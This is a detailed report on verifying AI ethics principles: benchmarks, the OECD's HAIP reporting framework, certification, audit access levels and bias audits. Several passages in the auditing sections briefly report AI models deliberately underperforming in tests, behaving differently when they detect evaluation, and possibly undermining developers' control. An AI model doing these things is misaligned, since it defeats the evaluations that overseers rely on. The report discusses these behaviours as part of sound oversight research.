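A regulator could check in minutes whether a developer has published the transparency report that the G7 Code calls for, but checking its accuracy would take much longer. Checking whether a system remains safe under misuse, as the OECD's principle on robustness expects, is harder still. Testers can prove that a model is unsafe by getting it to explain how to make a nerve agent, but a month of trying without success would not prove that it is safe, because other testers, or the same ones with more time, might succeed.

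A regulator can replace a principle such as fairness with a requirement that an examiner can verify. For example, it could demand 500 hours of red-teaming by outsiders, with a written response to every problem they find. The examiner would then be checking the developer's effort rather than the safety of the product. Similarly, management-system standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 set requirements for an organisation's processes.

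Some transparency requirements are easier to test than others. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) tried to turn the EU AI Act into tests for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. To check whether a model identifies itself as an AI, they asked it 74 yes-or-no questions, some deliberately misleading, and counted how often it denied being human. They proposed testing watermarks on generated text by measuring how often a detector finds them, including after someone paraphrases the text. But they found no adequate tool for explaining why a language model produced a particular answer, and no rigorous way to measure how good an explanation is.

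The OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI has the same imbalance. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 938 tools the catalogue held in July 2025. Transparency was the most common objective, followed by fairness and robustness, while few tools addressed explainability, security or environmental sustainability. The catalogue does not include every tool in use, and the study relied on the OECD's labels. Even so, if a government required developers to follow all the OECD Principles, they would find plenty of help with documentation but little with explaining a decision to the person it affects.

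### Mapping laws to benchmarks

Many developers test language models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers have tried to match these benchmarks to legal requirements, mostly the EU's, because the EU's AI Act is more detailed than the international guidelines. The Act lists ethical principles similar to the OECD's, so the results are also relevant to the guidelines.

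Guldimann and colleagues derived technical requirements from six of those principles and assigned benchmarks to each requirement. They then tested 12 models. Newer models have long since replaced all 12, so the scores are out of date, but some of the problems with the method are still relevant. Every model received full marks for protecting personal data because the available test could not detect memorised data in any of them. The researchers could not test "corrigibility", meaning how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome, because it had no clear technical definition. They also found that human oversight placed no technical requirement on a model in isolation, since oversight depends on how people use the system.

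Benchmarks also miss some of the most serious risks. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks with the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice, which helps developers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act. They used a language model to classify the questions, after checking it against human experts on a sample of 597. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned hallucination (presenting false information as fact). Only 31 questions in total concerned offensive hacking, and 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or automate AI research.

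Prandi and colleagues left out some specialist tests, including a biosecurity test that their survey found in documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, so developers may be testing for these dangers in ways the result doesn't capture. The result still shows that a developer could report excellent scores on well-known benchmarks without examining the risks that most concern regulators.

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) is one of several later, more detailed mappings. It links the parts of an evaluation to individual provisions of the AI Act and the Code of Practice. Such a table can help a developer organise its evidence, but its value is limited by the quality of the underlying tests.

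There is good reason to doubt that some of those tests measure what they are meant to. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same safety concept, such as bias or refusal of harmful requests, often did not rank the models in a similar order. How a benchmark was scored predicted its rankings better than the concept it was supposed to measure did.

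BBQ is often the only test of social bias that companies report when they release a model. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model may answer "John", but so may one that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that models' accuracy on BBQ tracked their results on reasoning tests more closely than their results on other bias tests. A developer could therefore improve its "fairness" score by making its model better at reasoning. BBQ also produces a separate bias score, but companies report it less often.

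Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. Bias may have several unrelated parts, so two sound tests could disagree. This is still a problem for a regulator, because a model could pass or fail depending on which test the law named.

Poor definitions and weak statistics add to the problem. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they were meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without a margin of error, an examiner can't tell whether a model that scores 91 against a pass mark of 90 really passed.

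Principles are harder to test in general-purpose models, because developers do not know every way customers will use them. The fairness calculation above needs a defined decision, a population and a record of what happened to people afterwards. A court or a bank may have all three, but a chatbot's developer usually has none. The 2026 International AI Safety Report also found that current evaluations often fail to predict performance in the real world, according to Lee Tiedrich's OECD blog post *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (2026).

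### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

Mittelstadt argues more broadly that principles worked in medicine because of institutions that AI development lacks. By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and many of these resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. Mittelstadt points to four differences between medicine and AI development.

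Doctors and patients both want the patient to get well, and doctors have a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. A company that builds software for an insurer owes its main duty to shareholders, and the people the software assesses may have quite different aims from the insurer.

Medicine has built up detailed accounts of good professional conduct over centuries, often after scandals. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, for example, followed Nazi experiments on prisoners. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable tradition.

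Hospitals have ethics committees, and professional bodies review hard cases and set precedents. In 2019, by contrast, AI developers had few tested ways to turn a principle into a design decision, and most existing methods had been tried mainly in universities.

Software engineers are harder to hold accountable than doctors, who can lose their licence to practise. In most countries engineers need no licence, and they can keep working even if a professional association expels them. Mittelstadt cites research in which a code of ethics had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless the organisation built it into its culture and enforced it.

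Mittelstadt's argument has held up unevenly. He wrote in 2019 that AI had no unified regulatory framework, but the EU has since adopted one. Developers also have far more tools, though they may not know how to use them. In *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations*, Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues (2025) studied a multinational with more than 50 business units and a company-wide charter on responsible AI. Its technical teams had tools for assessing fairness and explainability, but often could not find out which measures mattered for a particular product. Some units tested for fairness, while others looked only at performance. The evidence comes from interviews and documents at a single company, but it fits Mittelstadt's point about methods well.

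Medicine's history also suggests, in reply to Mittelstadt, that AI ethics may simply be at an earlier stage. The American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, dealt only with professional conduct, and its present detail came from long revision. But the medical profession learned from harms that people could see and trace to particular doctors, and someone wrongly rejected for a job because of an algorithm may never find out.

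### How law makes vague standards precise

A vague principle can still be enforced, because law often starts from vague standards. Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, from standards, which require judgement about the circumstances. A shop, for example, must take "reasonable care" to keep its floors safe. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) considers how quickly a grocery store should clean up a spill. No statute gives the number of minutes. If a court decides that an hour was too long on a busy afternoon, other shops learn more about what reasonable care means, and later cases add detail. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) explains that legislators don't write all this down in advance because nobody could list every reasonable action in every possible situation.

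"Appropriate" transparency could acquire a meaning in the same way. Mittelstadt would accept part of this, since he recommends using case studies of real AI systems to set precedents. But the method needs injured people who can sue, judges who can demand evidence, and decisions that bind others. The international guidelines provide none of these, so the comparison with reasonable care is a better argument for putting the principles into law than for leaving them voluntary. Courts are also slow, and a developer may have withdrawn a model years before a judge rules on it.

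Judges also have established methods for interpreting unclear texts, which keep their decisions fairly consistent. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts these with the written principles that some developers use to train their models, many of which are too vague to follow. Some also conflict, and methods of interpretation cannot make people agree on what the principles should say. When Anthropic invited the public to propose principles, one suggestion was that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations, and another was that it should not be trained on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion.

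A regulator could specify what a principle requires faster than the courts could. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose in *From Principles to Rules* that governments first require developers of the most capable models to follow broad safety principles, then replace these with specific rules as knowledge improves. Rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage developers to meet the wording of a rule without serving its purpose. A law that named the BBQ benchmark as the test for bias would have both problems.

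The proposal depends on close oversight by regulators and outside experts, because developers' interests differ from the public's. Schuett and colleagues also assume that regulators currently have limited expertise and access to information, so they call for governments to build capacity urgently. Until governments do, a developer under a broad legal duty would still largely decide for itself what the duty meant.

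## What do companies report about themselves, and what can be learned from it?

Few of the guidelines' requirements have an agreed test, so the main public evidence of how developers apply the G7 Code is the unchecked reports that companies publish about themselves through the OECD's reporting framework. By 30 November 2026, the OECD had published 60 reports from more than 40 organisations, ranging from Microsoft to a Korean preparatory school. Readers can learn from these reports which practices are common or rare, but not how well they work.

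### How the framework works

In March 2024, G7 ministers asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how organisations apply the Code. *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) describes a trial of a reporting framework that summer with 20 organisations from 10 countries. The OECD opened the framework on 7 February 2025. The first version had 39 questions in seven sections: identifying risks, managing risks and security, transparency, governance and incidents, labelling AI-generated content, safety research, and benefits to society.

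Most questions in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* are open-ended, and companies can answer at whatever length they like. They tick a box to confirm that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge. The OECD then publishes the answers in full.

Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff only confirm that an organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. They do not assess whether the answers are true. The OECD also states that listing a company is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the Code. It can remove a company that gave false information or acted contrary to its report, but someone else would probably have to discover the problem first.

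Eligible countries are members of the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, and Adherents to the OECD Recommendation. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that this rule shut out organisations from 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates. The study, by two American research organisations, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), is the most detailed outside assessment of the first reports.

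### One question and two companies

The OECD asks organisations how they test a model or system, for instance by red-teaming, to decide whether it is fit to move "beyond the development stage".

In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report*, published on 15 April 2025, OpenAI said it uses both human and automated red-teaming. Before it released GPT-4o, more than 100 outside testers with backgrounds in 29 countries tested successive versions over several months. OpenAI also said it had worked on testing with the American and British AI safety institutes and two independent laboratories, METR and Apollo. For details it linked to its system cards, the documents it publishes about individual models.

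The names are the most useful part of this answer, because a regulator or journalist can ask METR or Apollo what they tested. The number of testers is less informative, since a hundred people may find few problems either because a model is safe or because they had too little time. The answer contains no test results and no description of what result would have kept GPT-4o off the market.

OpenAI came closer to giving a criterion in its answer to a different question, about how it classifies risks. A model that scores "High" for a dangerous capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that scores "Critical" needs them before OpenAI develops it further. However, OpenAI wrote the scale itself and decides when safeguards are sufficient.

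Some of OpenAI's other answers were much shorter. It replied "yes" when asked whether it uses incident reports to help identify risks. When asked whether independent experts help it assess risks, it also said yes, and referred readers back to its answer about testing. Bogen and colleagues found that about a third of organisations referred back to their own earlier answers in this way.

TELUS Digital, a Canadian technology services company, marked several sections of the questionnaire as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. This may be accurate, but it means those sections cannot be compared with OpenAI's. A report's length does not show how much of the questionnaire the company answered. TELUS Digital's report is 43 pages long and OpenAI's is 30, according to Bogen and colleagues' table of submissions.

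### The OECD's reading of the first 20 reports

In September 2025, the OECD published its own analysis of the first 20 submissions, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025). According to the OECD's summary of the findings, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, larger technology firms concentrated on risks to society as a whole and had more advanced evaluation methods. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, much as OpenAI described.

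Companies that sell to consumers tended to publish documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts. Business customers may therefore know a good deal that the public doesn't. Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but few had adopted technical marks such as watermarks, which the Code also calls for. Many worked with governments and universities on transparency, and fewer with civil society groups.

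The finding on watermarks is more credible than most of the others because companies have little reason to understate what they do. More flattering answers deserve more caution. *Shaping trustworthy AI*, the OECD's earlier analysis of the first 19 reports, found that every participant claimed to manage risk in several layers. Because they all gave this answer, it can't help a reader tell careful developers from careless ones. The OECD also concluded that investment in safety research was growing, but it had no earlier reports to compare these with, so the conclusion depends on the companies' own accounts of their past.

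Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, noticed that companies emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. Companies may therefore have adopted some of the practices in these voluntary reports more because of binding law than because of the G7 Code, and listing a practice does not show which of the two prompted it.

### Why flexibility brings companies in and prevents comparison

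The OECD wanted the framework to attract many kinds of organisation and to let readers compare them, but these aims conflict. If it had demanded the hours of red-teaming and the failure rate for each model, the Korean school would have had nothing to report, and a developer with poor results would have had a good reason not to take part. Open questions allow both to take part, but their answers may have almost nothing in common.

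For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (2025), Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, researchers at universities in Tokyo and Osaka, interviewed people at 11 of the framework's first 19 participants in April and May 2025. Seven of the companies were Japanese and four were American, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Many interviewees found the purpose of some questions unclear. They didn't know whether to write about one model or the whole company, or whether to answer as a developer or as a user of AI. But some also valued the vagueness, because the broad term "advanced AI systems" left room for small language models and new kinds of product.

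The interviewees also wrote for different readers, some for international bodies or regulators and others for business customers, the general public or their own staff. Two honest companies could therefore produce quite different reports, because an engineer at a client company wants test procedures, while a student looking for a job wants a page in plain language.

Bogen and colleagues examined the 24 submissions published by late November 2025. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused on models. Only eight wrote mainly as developers, the group for whom the G7 wrote the Code. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages; Anthropic's was 10 pages and Microsoft's was 60.

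A third of the organisations linked extensively to other documents. A system card may well contain more detail than a questionnaire has room for, but a company can change or delete a linked page after the OECD has published the report. Bogen and colleagues found that some developers under intense public scrutiny gave less detail than their ample resources allowed and directed readers to documents of their own choosing.

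Their most important criticism is that most answers were "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave figures such as error rates, and they said they had privacy policies without explaining how they kept personal details out of a model's answers. Most also did not clearly distinguish what they already did from what they were planning or trying out. For example, "we test our models for bias" could refer to a routine check on every product or to a trial on one.

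This was partly due to the OECD's wording. In many questions, the OECD in effect asked whether an organisation did something, so a company could answer truthfully without explaining what it did, how often or with what result.

These criticisms come from reading the reports, so they don't depend on the study's survey, which is weaker evidence. Bogen and colleagues advertised the survey on LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels and received 110 responses, with researchers the largest group. About half of the respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail, a figure that can't be extended to the whole AI industry because of how the sample was recruited. Brookings discloses that Google, Microsoft and Amazon are among its donors, and one author had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time the study came out. All three companies had submitted reports, so there is reason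 for some caution about the study's praise for the framework, though less about its criticisms.

### Why participants objected to scoring

Outsiders could make the reports easier to compare by grading them. At a meeting in Tokyo on 3 June 2025, Ema and colleagues presented a set of criteria and a sample ranking, and some participants objected strongly. According to the OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, they feared that simple scores would discourage companies from taking part and lead them to write for the score instead of informing readers. The OECD heard a similar objection, that a ranking could penalise honesty.

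The concern that grading could penalise candid companies is reasonable. Suppose one company admits that its safety filter misses 5% of dangerous requests, while another writes only that its safeguards are robust. A careless grader might give the second company the better mark, but a grader could also reward the first for publishing a number. The objection therefore applies more to ranking companies by how safe they seem than to scoring how specific their answers are.

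Those who objected also had an interest in the outcome. As Bogen and colleagues point out, companies may resist comparison if it would expose gaps in their practices. The lack of comparison also hurts careful companies, which gain little reputation from describing their strong practices if outsiders cannot tell the best reports from the worst.

Ema and colleagues sided with the participants. They would treat a report as "credit for transparency efforts" and leave audits and quality checks to separate mechanisms. Bogen and colleagues would go further and have companies state, within the framework itself, which parts of a report an independent auditor had examined, who the auditor was, when they examined them, and what they found. This would let readers separate checked claims from unchecked ones without requiring a ranking.

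### What companies say they gain

Participants' main argument for reporting is that it improves how they work internally. To answer 39 questions, a company has to bring together engineers, lawyers and managers who may rarely discuss AI risk together. Many of Ema and colleagues' interviewees said this had helped departments co-ordinate and agree on who was responsible for what. Bogen and colleagues also describe the process as a way to find gaps and consolidate policies. They suggest it may encourage organisations with less developed procedures to improve their risk management, and give those with more developed ones a chance to reflect and co-ordinate.

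The effect probably varies widely. Some interviewees had mostly rearranged information their companies had already published, so the exercise is unlikely to have changed much there. Others had to gather new information, and several Japanese companies found it hard to explain the process to the departments involved. The evidence also comes largely from the people who wrote the reports, and better co-ordination does not necessarily make a product safer.

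The second argument is that a common questionnaire saves companies from explaining themselves differently to every government. Paula Goldman of Salesforce argues in *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* (OECD, July 2026) that countries' differing definitions of risk and transparency seriously hinder responsible use of AI, and that companies need a common language.

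The French organisation CeSIA compared the 2026 version of the questionnaire with the EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, 80% of the questions concerned matters that the EU rules cover, and 58% of those, or a little under half of all the questions, showed strong or partial alignment. This suggests that a company that has gathered evidence for European regulators can reuse much of it. The company still has to write a second document, because the OECD says that taking part does not count as compliance with any other framework.

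### Version 2.0 and the developers still missing

The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, and it addresses several earlier complaints. The questionnaire now distinguishes between developers of models, developers of applications and deployers, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to it. Several questions combine tick boxes with written explanations. New questions cover AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. As before, the OECD does not verify the answers.

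The numbers in circulation differ mainly because they come from different dates. The table follows the OECD's list of published reports.

| Date | Reports published since the launch | Of these, version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| End of April 2025 | 19 | None |
| End of May 2025 | 20 | None |
| Late November 2025 | 24 | None |
| End of December 2025 | 25 | None |
| 2 October 2026 | 56 | 31 |
| 30 November 2026 | 60 | 35 |

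The new format makes some practices easier to count. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 26 of the 31 organisations in the October group build or deploy agents, and 20 of those 26 report specific ways of identifying the risks. Only eight describe assessments that cover the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach, as well as the model. The written explanations are still needed because companies that report the same practice may mean quite different things by it, as the drop from 20 to eight illustrates.

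OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere have all reported under version 2.0. Google probably has too, although the OECD's list gives no name for the American entry that appears to be Google's. Meta, xAI and Mistral AI had not published a report under either version by 30 November 2026, though Meta and Mistral AI were familiar with the framework, having been among the 17 organisations that helped to shape it. All three companies may test their models as thoroughly as their competitors do, but without their reports, readers cannot compare how they and their competitors answer the same questions.

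Pledges have been a poor guide to participation so far. When version 2.0 came out, the OECD (2026) named 55 organisations that had promised to use it, including Mistral AI, Amazon and SoftBank. Six months later, about 20 of them had published a report. Amazon and SoftBank still had only their 2025 reports, although the OECD expects an update every year. Government support is much broader. In March 2026, *Hiroshima AI Process*, by the American campaign group CAIDP, counted 66 countries and regions in the group backing the process. CAIDP welcomes the reports but wants the G7 to turn the principles behind them into enforceable law.

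The OECD planned to base its next analytical review on reports received by 1 September 2026. On 23 November, its *Inside AI risk management* gave a new cut-off of 15 January 2027 and described the review as forthcoming. About 16 organisations have now reported under both versions of the questionnaire, so the review could be the first to examine whether companies changed their practices between reports. The change of questionnaire will make that harder, because a different answer may reflect a change in the question rather than in the company's practices.

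## What can an outside auditor or certifier establish?

Outside auditors can check much of what companies report about themselves, but what they can establish depends on whether they examine an organisation's processes, how a particular system behaves, or how the system affects people. A developer can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a well-run company could sell lending software that performs well in tests to a bank whose branch staff then refuse applicants unfairly because they misread its scores.

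| Object of the check | Typical question | Evidence | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation's processes | Did the company assess risks before release, as its policy requires? | Policies, records of decisions, interviews | Internal documents and staff |
| A system's behaviour | Can the model help someone break into a computer network? | Test results | The model, ideally with and without its safeguards |
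| Effects on people | Does the bank refuse qualified women more often than qualified men? | Records of real decisions, accounts from those affected | The deployer's data, and often the people themselves |

### Certifying a company's processes

Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that an organisation or product meets a named standard. The main standard for organisations that develop or use AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023. It requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on individuals and society, audit itself, and correct problems. An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data quality and suppliers. The organisation can leave out a control if it explains why.

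The certifier's auditors first read the company's documents to decide whether it is ready for a full audit. They then interview staff and sample records to see whether the company does what its documents describe. The company must correct any serious failure before it gets a certificate, which normally lasts three years. The auditors return at least once a year for a surveillance visit, which covers only part of the management system. They do a fuller audit before renewal.

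ISO and IEC published a companion standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, in July 2025. It adds to the general rules for certifiers, for instance on what auditors must know about AI and how long they should spend on an audit. National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain, can check whether a certifier meets these requirements. A certifier can also operate without accreditation, so a certificate's credibility depends on the body that issued it.

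Several large developers hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Amazon's cloud business announced one in November 2024 and Anthropic announced one in January 2025, both before ISO/IEC 42006 was published. Google and Microsoft have certificates for some of their AI products. Each certificate has a scope statement that names the activities or services it covers. Amazon's first certificate covered four cloud services, so it provided no evidence about the AI Amazon uses in its warehouses or recruitment.

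A certificate does not show that a model is safe or fair, even within the certificate's scope. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate or limit on dangerous capabilities, and the organisation chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk. Suppose a company decides that its hiring software may reject qualified women ten percentage points more often than qualified men. The company could still meet the standard if it documents the decision, has a manager approve it and monitors the gap.

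UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation encourages states to consider certifying AI systems, with different levels of audit (paragraph 56), and calls for international standards with measurable levels of safety and transparency (paragraph 64). ISO/IEC 42001 is less ambitious, since it certifies organisations rather than AI systems and sets no such levels.

Developers that want an outside check also face a confusing range of standards. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, cite a data set of more than 1,400 standards related to AI. They report that firms are unsure which rules to follow and whom to hire to check their compliance.

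### What different kinds of access reveal

Auditors have to test a system to judge its behaviour, and what they can find depends on how much the developer lets them see. They can use public documents to check whether a company's claims are consistent, but not whether they are true. They can try out requests on the public product, but the developer's filters may hide what the underlying model can do.

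A developer can give auditors more access through a special interface that offers several versions of a model and lets them switch off its safeguards. They can then find out what the model would do if a criminal got round those safeguards. Researchers call this black-box access, because the auditors see only what goes into the model and what comes out. Grey-box access adds some inside information, such as samples of training and testing logs. White-box access includes the model's weights and internal computations, which may help auditors detect a model that deliberately performs badly in tests.

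*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed practice up to December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had only the same access as an ordinary user. A few had early or privileged access, usually under confidential contracts.

Auditors may also need to speak to staff. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) reports the view of Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. He argues that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. An engineer can explain in a few minutes, for example, which of two conflicting test reports the company relied on.

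When evaluators get access also matters. They have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) objects that a model may already have caused harm while the company was using it internally, that much of the risk depends on the controls around a model, and that some models can tell when they are being tested. Apollo Research carries out such evaluations and would gain from wider access, but its first objection holds regardless, because a final test cannot prevent harm that has already occurred.

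Some evidence supports the last objection. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. An auditor working in a developer's offices could therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does.

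### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit of a leading developer state how much confidence it justifies. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels auditors look mainly for mistakes, and at the higher ones they also try to rule out deception.

| Level | Duration and access | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
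| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; an interface to several versions of a system, some internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months; logs, safety documentation, decision records, staff in several departments | Negligence; selective reporting of good test results | Undisclosed models; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
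| AAL-3 | Years; the internals of all models, and any process or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

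Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as very uncertain, but for a company that spends billions on computing, they are probably a smaller obstacle than having to show outsiders its secrets.

After a three-week AAL-1 audit, an auditor might report finding no evidence that a system could reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could also repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that managers had followed the release procedure. An AAL-1 audit would probably provide the independent external testing that the G7 Code asks for. Checking that a developer manages risk throughout a system's life, as the OECD expects, would require at least an AAL-2 audit, because the evidence is in decision records and in what staff say.

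The proposal focuses on whole companies because a correct finding about one system can give a false impression of the rest. A company may have a well-protected public chatbot and a riskier internal model with wider permissions. It may add a tool to the chatbot a week after the audit, or store the model's weights so carelessly that a thief could take them and run the model without safeguards. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion and withdraw it when those assumptions no longer hold.

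They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers no more than about a year behind the best models, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They considered AAL-4 infeasible when they wrote. Their scheme is meant for models whose weights remain private. It applies only partly to a developer that releases its weights, because anyone can then test the model but nobody can monitor every copy.

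Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they stand to benefit from demand for audits. Miles Brundage's own institute, AVERI, plans some pilot projects but does not aim to become a regular auditor, according to his *The Launch of AVERI*. The proposal also openly describes the limits of a cheap audit, which a sales document probably wouldn't do.

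### Early audits inside the leading companies

Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits. According to Le Fil IA's *Un audit de trois semaines sur site chez OpenAI* (2026), METR and Redwood Research have since examined OpenAI more closely, spending three weeks there and finding serious gaps in its monitoring of AI agents, but OpenAI redacted large parts of their 61-page report.

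In November 2026 OpenAI announced a pilot with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on secure on-site work, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Under Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to undermine developers' methods of controlling them, both during training and when OpenAI uses them internally. Transluce agreed to spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

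NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, and that many safety researchers said the pilot fell well short of that. Within three weeks, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had limited the assessment to "one part of one model's training". Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

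The pilot had not produced results by early December, so it is too soon to judge its value. Four months on site would be as long as an AAL-2 audit, but a study of part of one model's training would reveal little about the company as a whole. Apollo had negotiated the right to publicly explain the limits of its work. Without that right, readers of its eventual report might have assumed it had seen everything it asked for.

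### UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment

Tests of a model cannot show everything that will happen when a school or hospital uses it. An impact assessment is a structured study of whom a system may harm and how, ideally done before release. UNESCO published a method for these assessments, the Ethical Impact Assessment, in 2023. It is mainly for public bodies that buy AI systems, but developers can use it too.

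Suppose a city wants software to rank families waiting for social housing. The project team first describes the system, its purpose and the people it will affect. It asks whether the city needs AI or a simple points system would work just as well. It also records who is responsible for the project and which groups it has consulted, such as tenants and homeless people.

The team then works through UNESCO's principles. Under fairness, it might find that the data leave out families without a permanent address. Under human oversight, it would name the official who can overrule a ranking. The team considers how serious and likely each possible harm is, and what to do about it.

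An outsider who reviews a completed UNESCO assessment can see whether the team asked sensible questions and consulted the people affected, but not whether its predictions are right. If nobody reviews it, the assessment is another form of self-reporting. There is very little public evidence that developers use the method. None of the leading AI companies appears to have published a completed assessment of a major model, so the method's effect on their decisions is unknown.

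### New York City's compulsory bias audits

New York City has tried to measure effects on people after deployment. Its Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring or promotion tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The law applies to employers, not to the developers that build the tools, although some developers publish audits too.

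The auditor calculates what share of each sex and racial group the tool selects, then divides each share by the highest one to get the group's impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, which just meets the 80% rule of thumb. Local Law 144 has no pass mark, however, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

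Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and notices to candidates from only 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because the law covers only some tools and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs is one of them. An employer can conclude that its software merely assists a human recruiter and publish nothing, and outsiders then cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or has ignored the law.

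Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits and found 116, in 44 reports, published up to early November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found that 96% of the individual ratios in a smaller sample were above 0.8. The two results are compatible because an audit can contain a dozen or more ratios, and one ratio below 0.8 is enough to put it in the 53%.

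Missing data makes even the good ratios hard to trust. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the auditors left those people out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference this could make. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate lies between these limits:

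s/(a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(a + x)

The limits come from assuming that all the unknown applicants belong to that group and that the tool either rejected or selected all of them. Suppose 50 applicants in the example above had not stated their sex. The women's selection rate could be anywhere from 27% (40/150) to 60% (90/150). If the men's rate stays at 50%, the women's impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2.

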